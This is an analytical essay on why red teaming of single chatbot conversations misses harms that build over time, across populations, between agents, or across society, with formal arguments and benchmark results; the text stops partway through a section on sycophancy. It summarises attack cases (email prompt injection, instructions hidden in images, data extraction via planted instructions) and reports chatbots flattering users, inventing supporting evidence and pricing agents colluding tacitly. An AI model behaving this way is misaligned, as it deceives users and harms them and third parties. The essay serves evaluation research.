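# Harms of AI Systems That Red Teaming of Single Conversations Cannot Find

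## What red teaming tests, and four kinds of harm outside its view

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an opponent would. The "red" comes from war games. In the tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red pieces for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). Computer security specialists began using the method in the 1980s, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) took it from them. When the system is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people usually red team it by holding conversations with it and trying to make it produce something it should not.

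Red teaming spread quickly. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more than 2,000 volunteers had attacked the largest models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and a US executive order (since rescinded) had required developers of high-risk models to share the results of all their red-team safety tests. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that developers present red teaming as proof of their public responsibility, and regulators rely on it to protect against social harm.

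However, judging single conversations misses some of the harm that AI systems may do. Some harm builds up over months of use, and some exists only across millions of answers. Some arises between AI agents that deal with one another, and some comes from changes to a profession that are so slow nobody can date them.

### How an exercise runs

In conversation-level red teaming, testers adversarially probe a model within single sessions and judge the transcripts. A session is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a model.

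A red teaming exercise begins with a threat. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, advises starting from the damage that could follow in the real world and working backwards to the ways someone might cause it. The testers, who know what the model must not do, then open sessions with it and try one strategy after another, such as a plain request, a request in an unusual encoding, or a request that unfolds over many turns. A person or another model compares the transcript of each session with the developer's policy on what the model may and may not produce. Any breach goes to the engineers, who may retrain the model, add a filter or change the product, and testers can then attack the new version.

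In one Microsoft operation, for example, the red team tested whether a model that accepted images as well as text would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused typed requests, but it often complied when the testers wrote their instructions on an image. The team attributed the weakness to insufficient safety training and left the mitigation to the product teams, because Microsoft's red team only identifies risks.

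The testers may be salaried specialists, outside experts, volunteers or crowdworkers. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Early in its model development, Anthropic asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot behave badly and to assess whether the replies were harmful, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Teams also reuse collections of hostile prompts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four such collections, including HarmBench, which holds about 2,400 test cases. A common score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful response.

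Red teaming is most useful for finding weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. A safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, can only measure harms its makers already had in mind. Microsoft's testers connected a language model to speech software and built a working prototype of an automated phone scammer. In another operation, they used prompts in a little-spoken language to discover a product's internal functions, planted instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Simple tricks of this sort often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect real attackers to prefer them.

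A successful attack is also hard to dispute, because the transcript records it, but a failed attack proves much less. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, says that red teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose an AI assistant summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden command for the assistant to ignore its instructions and display a malicious link. The hazard, or source of possible harm, is that language models often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from the text they are only reading. The harm is the resulting damage, such as stolen data or a computer infected with malware. The risk is how likely and how severe that damage is.

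Red teaming is good at finding hazards but provides much less information about risk. The attack success rate is the share of testers' chosen attempts that succeed, not the probability of failure in ordinary use. If 20 out of 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 5 per cent, but nobody yet knows what share of ordinary users would ever encounter the failure or how much it would harm them. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, saying that a list of possible harms does not predict risk until someone has measured how severe and likely the harms are and whom they affect.

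A test's unit of analysis is what it evaluates, which may be a single response, a session, a user followed over time, a population of users or a whole society. Conversation-level red teaming evaluates responses and sessions.

Longer test sessions only partly help to find harms that appear when a user is followed over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how to study people's use of chatbots over long periods, separates the amount of text from the passage of time. Forty messages sent in one agitated hour can contain as many words as forty sent over forty evenings, but they come from people in very different situations. A model that estimates elapsed time from the volume of text could miss an escalation that any acquaintance would notice. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) goes further and treats long-term harms as different in kind from those of a single long conversation, because the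 timescale determines what counts as a harm and whether the person can perceive it.

### Four kinds of harm

The cases below are constructed ones, and they show only what each kind of harm would look like.

Accumulative harm grows through repeated use, even though each session is acceptable. For example, a man believes that his former employer cheated him, and he tells a chatbot about it every evening. The chatbot sympathises, agrees that he has reason to be angry and suggests that he write down what happened. A reviewer who read any one of these conversations would pass it, and might even praise it. After four months, the man has stopped seeing the friends who disagreed with him and thinks about little else. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot made him worse or only kept him company. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites reports of two suicides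 in which the users had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months before their deaths, but notes that the accounts do not establish causation.

Population-scale harm appears only across many outputs or users, even though each output is acceptable on its own. Suppose several million school-leavers ask which degree offers good job prospects, and the same model recommends the same three subjects to nearly all of them. The advice is accurate and well argued, and it would serve any one student well. Once enough students follow it, however, those three fields become overcrowded, others run short of people, and the advice is no longer true. Testers examining single conversations could not find this harm, because no individual answer is bad.

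Multi-agent harm comes from interaction among AI agents, and nobody can trace it to one agent's faulty output. For example, two hotels on the same street might each tell an agent to set room rates that earn as much as possible over the year. Each agent sees the other's rates and matches any cut within the hour, so neither hotel gains guests by cutting. Both agents stop cutting, and rates settle well above the competitive level without the agents ever exchanging a message. Guests at both hotels overpay, but someone who read either agent's log separately would see an assistant sensibly monitoring the market.

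Slow societal effects are changes in work, skills, knowledge or institutions that take years to show. In a hypothetical case, radiologists at a large hospital start reading scans with software that marks suspicious areas. Their accuracy improves, and trainees learn with the marks switched on. Fifteen years later the senior staff have retired, and few people in the department can read a difficult scan unaided or recognise that the software has missed something. The information people rely on could also decline gradually. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which synthetic content degrades the information environment and weakens oversight of later systems.

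The categories overlap, since a habit that slowly harms one user may do the same to a million at once. In all of them, the transcript of a harmful case can read exactly like the transcript of a harmless one. A red team can still find warning behaviours, which are visible in one session and which researchers think cause harm later. If the chatbot in the grievance case flatters its users, for example, a tester can show that in ten minutes, but cannot show that the flattery leads to harm.

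### The charge that red teaming is too narrow

Researchers had been saying for some time that red teaming covers less than its reputation suggests. In an early and much-cited version of this argument, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research literature and recent industry exercises and found little agreement on what the term covered. Exercises differed in their purpose (often vague), what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what decisions followed. People usually repeat their conclusion that offering red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", but leave out that they also allowed that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors, together with other methods.

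Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is narrow because most exercises attack a finished model, whereas the military and security traditions questioned whole plans from the start. They therefore distinguish micro-level red teaming, which probes the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines a system across seven stages from inception to retirement. At inception, a macro-level team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to address second-order effects, such as changes in user behaviour and in the workforce.

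The proposal is weakest on that last request. A group of experts can imagine that radiologists will lose a skill, and doing so is useful before a hospital buys the software, but finding out whether they do lose it takes years and a comparison group. System-level red teaming widens the range of hazards a team considers, but so far it is a framework with recommendations, without a trial of how much more it would catch.

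Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate the prompt collections used in red teaming. The practitioners' training shaped whether they saw the task as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories, and their ideas of risk tended to leave out the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. On this reading, part of the explanation lies in red teaming's military origins, where a threat is a hostile person trying to break the system. The man with the grievance does not fit that definition because he is not attacking anything.

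Microsoft's experience complicates that explanation. Its red team also plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident, so red teaming doesn't have to assume hostile intent. But the unit of analysis stays the same, since a tester who plays an ordinary user for an afternoon still produces a transcript of one afternoon.

Practitioners claim less for the method than its critics sometimes suppose. Drawing on more than 80 operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues present red teaming as a way to imitate real attacks on complete products and to explore harms that no benchmark yet covers. In two of their eight lessons, they concede that harms such as offensive or dangerous content are pervasive but difficult to measure, and that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. CSET attributes much of the trouble to how outsiders interpret the results. When a company announces that it will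 red-team a model for safety, the public takes this as an assurance that the model will be safe, though the exercise only records how the model behaved under certain conditions at one moment. The workshop's organisers would keep red teaming and supplement it, for instance with limited releases to small groups of users, similar to software beta tests.

So the disagreement is mostly about public claims. Hardly anyone proposes to stop red teaming, and the transcript is the right place to look for leaked private data or instructions for making a weapon.

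### How much testing looks beyond the model

In 2023, other evaluations mostly did not cover the harms that red teaming misses. Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected more than 200 safety evaluations of generative AI published between January 2018 and December 2023. They sorted them by how much context each took into account, using the three layers set out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The capability layer covers what the model produces, the human-interaction layer covers what happens to people who use it, and the systemic layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

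Most of the evaluations were in the capability layer and assessed outputs in isolation. Most evaluated text, while only four evaluated audio and none evaluated video. Few covered harms to human autonomy, malicious use, or socioeconomic and environmental damage. Even areas with many evaluations could have a narrow focus. Of 95 evaluations of misrepresentation and toxic content, 23 per cent measured bias by linking two genders with occupations. The review included only publications in English and is now nearly three years old.

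*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive later count, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. The researchers scored each for detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and the third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the sampling, because the researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of these topics, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it did not cover. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias fell too. These declines are harder to attribute to the sampling.

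These figures do not show whether more evaluations now examine effects on people and institutions, because Reuel and colleagues excluded effects that depend on how people deploy a model, such as lost trust, inequality and changes in labour. Their interviews with developers suggest why the gap might persist. One participant from a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A study that follows the same users for six months will rarely meet either of the first two conditions.

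## Why a transcript cannot contain the evidence: the theoretical argument

A reviewer who receives two identical records has to give both the same verdict. If only one of the two users came to harm, the verdict is wrong for one of them, however carefully the reviewer reads. In *Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence*, Dutta and Kandala (2026) formalized this argument for tests of AI systems that people use for mental health support. They call the problem Temporal Safety Non-Identifiability. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data fit more than one value of it and more data of the same kind would not settle which is right.

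### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the full history of one user's interactions with a system, which Dutta and Kandala call a trajectory and write as τ (tau). Each step of the trajectory includes what the user typed or expressed, what the system did, the history and context up to then, and the user's risk-relevant state, such as distress or dependency. The trajectory includes this state even if nobody observed it. A trajectory can cover a few turns or a year of sessions.

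Every trajectory τ has a safety status, S(τ). In the simplest version, the status is either safe or unsafe, but it can also be a probability of harm.

A test never keeps the whole trajectory τ. It might keep a score for each reply, an average over the conversation, or a count of how often the system mentioned a crisis line. The compression function φ (phi) reduces the trajectory to what the test keeps, φ(τ). A human or machine evaluator then applies a scoring rule g, and the verdict is g(φ(τ)).

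A test suffers from Temporal Safety Non-Identifiability if there are two trajectories, τ and τ′, for which

φ(τ) = φ(τ′) but S(τ) ≠ S(τ′).

If two trajectories have the same φ but different true statuses, no scoring rule that uses only φ can be right about both. The evaluator receives the same input for each, so it must return the same verdict, which is wrong for at least one of them.

Guessing does not help either. If the evaluator calls this record unsafe with probability q, the evaluator is right about the harmed user with probability q and about the unharmed user with probability 1 − q. The average accuracy on this pair is therefore 1/2 for any q, no better than a coin toss.

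Two invented users, Ana and Ben, each talk to a chatbot four times about a divorce. A reviewer scores each session out of 10 for safety and keeps only the scores, which are 9, 8, 9 and 9 for both users. Ana's conversations are a week apart, and she sleeps normally and sees her sister at weekends. Ben's are on four consecutive nights, between two and five in the morning, and he has stopped answering his sister's calls. Because their scores are identical, any pass mark would either pass both users or fail both.

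The reviewer could distinguish Ana from Ben by keeping the time of each message. In Dutta and Kandala's example, two systems end with the same symptom score, the same average quality rating and the same number of crisis-line mentions, but one acted at the first credible sign of danger and the other acted several turns later. A reviewer could also tell these systems apart if the test preserved the order of events. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* therefore recommends that evaluators judge the whole course of an interaction and set criteria for stepping in when risk builds up over time.

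But suppose Ben had written the same words as Ana at the same hours, and had differed from her only in his sleep and his silence towards his sister. Then even a complete, time-stamped log would be the same for both users. Transcript testing could not tell their cases apart, because the deciding fact is not in the text. Neither better methods of reading the logs nor more logs of the same kind would supply it.

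The proposition holds only if its condition is met, and it sets a demanding standard because the evaluator has to be right every time. Transcripts can be informative without meeting that standard. If 20 in 1,000 users with one kind of transcript come to harm, and 2 in 1,000 with another kind, a developer can learn a good deal about risk from transcripts without being able to tell whether a particular user was harmed. Dutta and Kandala call their result "deliberately modest" and do not dismiss simpler measures. How much transcripts miss in practice depends on how much outcomes vary among people whose transcripts look alike, which cannot be worked out mathematically.

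### What the user does not type

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to doubt. In clinical work, the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least, while a patient whose speech is disorganised and detached from reality may be no danger to anyone. People can also deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, even if the chatbot produces nothing overtly unsafe.

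They propose measuring the person as well as the text. After a short conversation, researchers would ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track the participants' sleep and behaviour. In Dutta and Kandala's terms, the retained record would then include the user's state.

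The article rests on clinical experience and published cases, and has no new data on how often similar transcripts conceal different states. Some of the cases also weaken its argument. In one, a chatbot allegedly gave a suicidal 16-year-old practical instructions after months of conversation, a reply any reviewer would fail. That case supports testing longer conversations more than the claim that the danger is not visible in the text. Morrin and colleagues themselves want to keep checking single replies for acute hazards.

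### Reporting what a test kept

Dutta and Kandala propose a reporting standard, SCOPE (Safety Claims Over Preserved Evidence), under which evaluators claim safety only for properties when their test kept the evidence needed to judge them. They do not ask every developer to run a year-long study. The standard has eight fields, filled in below with invented entries for a red team that tested a chatbot's handling of self-harm.

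| SCOPE field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The chatbot refuses to give instructions for self-harm |
| Evaluation horizon | One session of up to 20 turns |
| Unit of analysis | The session |
| Temporal determinants | Refusals may weaken as the session gets longer |
| Preserved evidence | The full text, in order |
| Unsupported claims | That months of use do not create dependency |
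| Outcome linkage | None, because no real users took part |
| Privacy constraints | Testers wrote every message, so the log holds no user data |

SCOPE-MH, a version for mental health, adds five things for evaluators to check over time: whether the system keeps a consistent stance, whether replies that are acceptable on their own add up to harm, whether the system steps in early enough, whether it recovers after a mistake, and whether it refers the user to human help at the right moment and in the right way.

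The sixth field is the most useful because it would require a developer to write down which conclusions the exercise cannot support. That would counter the public misreading of red-team announcements that CSET described. However, a developer could fill in the table honestly, enter "None" under "Outcome linkage" for every product, and never learn what happens to users.

### A test on 131 counselling conversations

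Dutta and Kandala also compared the two kinds of evidence on real conversations, and scoring turn by turn did better than tracking change over time. They used AnnoMI, a set of 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. Trained coders had labelled the turns, and experts had rated the quality of each conversation as high or low. Dropping two conversations with too few labelled client remarks left 110 rated high and 21 rated low.

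The per-turn score was the share of the therapist's turns that were questions or reflections (restatements of what the client has said). It averaged 0.60 in the good conversations and 0.29 in the poor ones. The temporal signal was the share of the client's remarks that resisted change in the first half of the conversation minus the share in the second half, so a positive number means that resistance faded. It averaged +0.06 in the good conversations and −0.05 in the poor ones.

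Dutta and Kandala compared the two measures using Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two group averages by the spread within the groups. The per-turn score had a d of 1.599 and the temporal signal had a d of 0.462. The temporal difference was statistically significant on one standard test (p = 0.037) but not on another that makes fewer assumptions about the data (p = 0.112), and they treat it as preliminary.

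With thresholds set for flagging poor conversations, the per-turn score caught 19 of the 21 poor ones and wrongly flagged 55 of the 110 good ones. The temporal signal caught 7 and wrongly flagged 13. Using both together caught the same 19 as the per-turn score alone.

Dutta and Kandala reply that trained coders will rarely be available to label every turn in routine AI testing, and that the temporal signal raised far fewer false alarms. The second reply is weak because a detector that flags less will usually raise fewer false alarms, and the temporal signal missed two-thirds of the poor conversations. The per-turn score was clearly better when measured across all thresholds, with an area under the curve of 0.865 against 0.608 for the temporal signal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

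Individual conversations make a better case for keeping the order of events. In one, a therapist told a client with asthma to get rid of a dog the client had owned for twelve years. The client's remarks had all been neutral up to the midpoint, but four resistant ones in a row followed the instruction. Both measures flagged this conversation, but only the temporal record showed where it went wrong. In another, about giving up smoking, the client's early motivation faded, but neither measure flagged it. The order of the turns contained the evidence, but the researchers' simple formula did not detect it.

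None of this disproves the proposition, which is about pairs of cases, not averages. But the evidence does count against a common extension of the argument, that judging single turns must miss most of what matters. Therapists who handled individual turns badly also tended to have bad conversations, and chatbots may be similar. If so, warning behaviours that a red team finds in ten minutes could predict later harm fairly well.

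The test cannot settle that, though. The therapists were human, the experts rated the quality of the counselling rather than the clients' outcomes, and good motivational interviewing consists largely of the questions and reflections that the per-turn score counts. Both measures also came from the transcripts, so the comparison does not cover facts the clients never mentioned.

### Properties of a set of answers

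A single record also leaves out all the others, and the harm in the school-leavers' degree advice came from all the answers taken together.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) addresses this problem in computer security. It defines a trace as the sequence of states in one run of a program, and represents a system as the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in P, written T ⊆ P. For example, the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file is a trace property. An inspector can check it by examining runs one at a time and stopping at the first violation.

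A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its full set of traces T. A system has the hyperproperty if T ∈ H. An example from Clarkson and Schneider is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay under one second. A run with a three-second delay is acceptable if enough other runs are fast, so an inspector cannot pass or fail that run without information about the others. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the field since then and also classifies requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

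If each chatbot session is treated as a trace, equal treatment is a hyperproperty. Suppose two applicants with the same qualifications ask what salary to request, and the chatbot suggests 52,000 to the one called Thomas and 47,000 to the one called Fatima. Either figure could be reasonable advice, and the difference appears only when the two sessions are compared. *CertiFair* (2022), a framework for checking the fairness of neural networks, therefore searches over pairs of inputs, whereas a single bad input is enough to show that a network is easily fooled. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) includes a similar rule that if two processes competing for a shared resource swap roles, the access they receive must swap too.

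Variety of outputs is also a hyperproperty. If it were a trace property, there would be a list of acceptable answers, and any chatbot that gave only answers from the list would count as varied. A chatbot that recommends nursing to some students and many other degrees to the rest is varied, so "study nursing" would have to be on the list. But then a chatbot that recommends nursing to everyone would also count as varied. Since it isn't varied, no such list exists.

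Equal treatment and variety differ in how testers can show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if k traces are always enough to demonstrate a violation. Equal treatment is 2-safety for a system that always gives the same answer to the same question, so the two salary suggestions are enough to prove a violation. But language models answer partly at random, so testers need many matched pairs to be sure the name caused the difference.

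No fixed number of answers can prove a lack of variety in this strict sense, because later answers might always be different. The same is true of a high mean response time, because enough fast runs can always bring the average down. Testers therefore have to estimate variety statistically, and detecting a small loss takes a large sample.

Another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is closer to what red teams worry about. A system stores a secret in k pieces, each useless on its own, and each run may output one piece. Every run looks harmless, but someone who collects all k pieces can reconstruct the secret. A person could get a dangerous procedure out of a chatbot in the same way, by asking one innocent-looking question per session.

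Hyperproperties can be tested. Clarkson and Schneider prove that an inspector can check any k-safety requirement by running k copies of the system side by side and treating the combined record as a single trace. *CertiFair* does this with two copies of a neural network. If a red team with a thousand transcripts sent matched prompts, it may already have the evidence of unequal treatment, but someone has to compare the answers to find it.

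### When the missing fact is another agent

Whether an agent's behaviour is harmful may also depend on a fact about a different agent, which the first agent's log omits. In the case of the two hotels whose agents stopped cutting prices, one hotel's log shows that its rival has kept its rate at 180 a night. The rival may have high costs, or its agent may have learned that cutting prices doesn't pay. Guests are overpaying because of how the agents interact only in the second case, but the first hotel's log is the same in both.

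*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden goal, may be able to reach it together. The smallest case needs three capabilities. Suppose one agent can find out when a house is empty, another can open its electronic lock, and a burglary requires both. A tester who examines either agent alone will never see a burglary. A diagram that draws arrows from one capability to another won't show the danger either, because neither capability leads to the burglary by itself. The result matters because it is common to approve components one by one and then connect them.

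Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion about groups of agents and a stronger one about single agents. They show that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can predict this in principle, but the problem remains intractable.

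These worst-case results rule out a method that always works, but some methods may still work most of the time. Testers can recover the missing fact by logging all the agents together, but the work grows quickly with the number of agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, not counting groups of three.

### The sampling limit is a different problem

Even when a transcript would show the failure, testers can miss it if they run too few sessions. This sampling limit is easy to calculate.

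Suppose a red team runs 10,000 independent sessions and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. In general, the upper bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication and might conclude there was no risk.

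If people then hold 100 million sessions with the chatbot, a failure rate at the upper bound would mean 30,000 failures. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. A million test sessions without a failure would lower that upper bound to 300.

In practice the bound is often looser than the formula gives. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory, points out that testers often write many prompts from one template, so the results are not independent. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between their results, 10,000 prompts provide as much evidence as roughly 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000. When an expert sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, they count as one trial.

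The test prompts may also differ from what users write. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks match real attacks. Without an assumption linking test prompts to real use, a clean test result puts no upper bound on harm in that use.

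Kaur nevertheless defends such tests where failures are common. A model that fails 1 time in 100 would pass 520 independent prompts only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time. Skilled attackers can also provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrative calculations, a single run of a campaign that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts.

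More sessions and better attackers therefore reduce the sampling limit but not the structural limit. The rule of three bounds the rate of failures that a reviewer would mark as failures, and Ben's sessions all passed. Ben would still be awake at four in the morning after a billion more sessions like them, even though they would lower the bound to 3 in a billion.

Medical researchers have long distinguished between studying too few patients and studying them for too short a time. When a trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for reviewers of medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. A trial that gives people a drug for one day cannot detect damage that takes a year to appear, whether it enrolls 10,000 people or 10 million.

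## Simulated users and tests for warning behaviours: how far testing before release can reach

A red team could respond to the case of Ana and Ben in two ways. It could simulate Ben by having a second language model play him over weeks of late-night conversations, and record how the simulated Ben sleeps and whether he answers his sister. Or it could test in one session for behaviour that harms people later, such as agreeing with whatever they already believe. If either method worked, a developer could find accumulative harm before releasing the product.

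Simulation avoids the formal problem. The testers decided how Ben slept, so their record includes his state as well as his words. But only the chatbot's half of the conversation is real. The testers, or the model playing Ben, made up his decline.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argued for both simulated users and tests for warning behaviours. By interaction harms they mean harms that develop through repeated exchanges between a person and an AI system, such as emotional dependence or overreliance, rather than through a single bad output. They make the common criticism that most safety tests judge outputs in isolation, and add that the tests treat all users as alike. In their terms, a test with simulated users can count as interactive if it captures how user and system adapt to each other and if researchers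 have validated its results on real people, which is much harder to do.

### Building a simulated user

Suppose a red team wants to test the earlier case of the man who believes his former employer cheated him. The details below are invented.

The testers start with a persona, a written description of the man's circumstances, beliefs and writing style, and of what he wants from the chatbot. A language model called the simulator reads the persona and writes his messages. The testers also write a timeline of events. In week two a lawyer turns down his case, in week five a friend tells him to let it go, and in week nine he misses a job interview. The testers use the same events for every chatbot so they can compare the replies.

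Both the chatbot and the simulator then need a memory between sessions. The chatbot has whatever memory the product gives it. The simulator gets a summary of what the man has heard so far and how it has affected him, and the testers need a rule for deciding that effect. They might decide that his certainty rises by one point out of ten whenever the chatbot agrees with him. That rule determines much of the result in advance, because an agreeable chatbot will always make the man certain. The testers could let the simulator decide the effect instead, but then they would be relying on a language model's guess about how people change.

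Finally, a person or a judge model scores the whole path. The score might record when the chatbot first questioned the man's story, whether it stopped after he objected, and whether it ever suggested that he talk to someone else.

### Short simulations

ImpactBench, released in October 2026, has most of these parts but no memory between sessions, because each test is one conversation of at most six turns. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran ten current models through 48,540 such conversations. They tested for 809 behaviours, 460 desirable (such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning) and 349 undesirable (such as excessive flattery).

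Each behaviour had three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A scenario consisted of a persona, a goal and a few "anchors", actions the simulated user must try to take at particular turns. In one scenario, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and at the third turn stresses that the enrolment deadline is close. Anchors made the test more repeatable. With them, repeated runs of the same scenario differed 6.1 per cent of the time in which planned objectives they covered, compared with 18.9 per cent without them.

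The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1 per cent. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour only 16.3 per cent of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure got Claude Sonnet 5 to write a thesis statement, an outline and then the entire essay, although the model refused to invent citations.

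Some failures appeared only after the simulated user pushed, so a test that stopped at the first answer would have missed them. One user complained about an unhelpful sister and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood the user better than she did. The model first explained how its responses differed from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a more responsive outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

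These percentages do not estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the simulator was told to provoke failures. Reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71 per cent of the conversations they sampled. The scoring is also uncertain. The judge model agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3 per cent of reviewed cases, but on four behaviours that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44 to 73 per cent of the time. The simulated student who received a finished essay had no skill to lose, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues add that their test measures stand-ins for human impact and cannot represent dependency, changes of belief or the erosion of skill.

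Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested a remedy in a longer simulation, reported in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. A chatbot held 12-turn conversations with nine synthetic personas under three policies. It received periodic reminders to stay grounded, one safety instruction at the start, or neither. Two judge models then scored how far the chatbot had confirmed the persona's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

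Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The result is fairly consistent for a small sample, since the reported p-value of 0.0078 is possible only if at least eight of the nine personas scored lower. However, the researchers found no difference between repeated grounding and a single instruction at the start, so the pilot gives no reason to think that the repetition mattered. The pilot also measured only the chatbot's words, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the intervention would help a patient.

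### Beliefs under repeated agreement

Simulations can also represent the user's beliefs as numbers. An illustrative calculation shows how small effects could build up.

A user thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a neighbour is spying on him, and he mentions it to a chatbot once per session. Each time, the chatbot says that his suspicion is understandable and that the signs fit. He treats this as weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, meaning that he thinks the chatbot would be 1.2 times as likely to agree if he were right as if he were wrong. Under Bayes' rule, he multiplies his odds by 1.2 each time. He starts at odds of 1 to 19, so after n sessions his odds are

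(1/19) × 1.2ⁿ.

After one session, his belief is 5.9 per cent, which no reviewer would find alarming. After twenty sessions, his odds have grown by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, to about 2 to 1, so his belief is about 67 per cent.

His mistake is to count twenty endorsements from the same chatbot as independent evidence. If he counted them all as one, he would stay at 5.9 per cent, and if he realised that the chatbot agrees with everybody, he would stay at 5 per cent.

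The result also depends heavily on the likelihood ratio:

| Likelihood ratio per endorsement | Belief after 1 session | Belief after 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 5.9% | 67% |
| 1.3 | 6.4% | 91% |

A one-session experiment would need to be very precise to tell 5.5 per cent from 6.4 per cent. Yet by the twentieth session, one of these users still doubts the story and the other is nearly convinced.

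Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She wants to know whether a statement such as "vaccines are safe" is true, and starts out 50 per cent confident that it is. In each round, she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.

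The parameter π is the probability that the chatbot flatters the user in a given round. The researchers varied π from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident in the falsehood. A user who trusts the chatbot completely multiplies her odds of the falsehood being true by 1.5 for each report that supports it, so she reaches 99 per cent once those reports outnumber the reports for the truth by 12.

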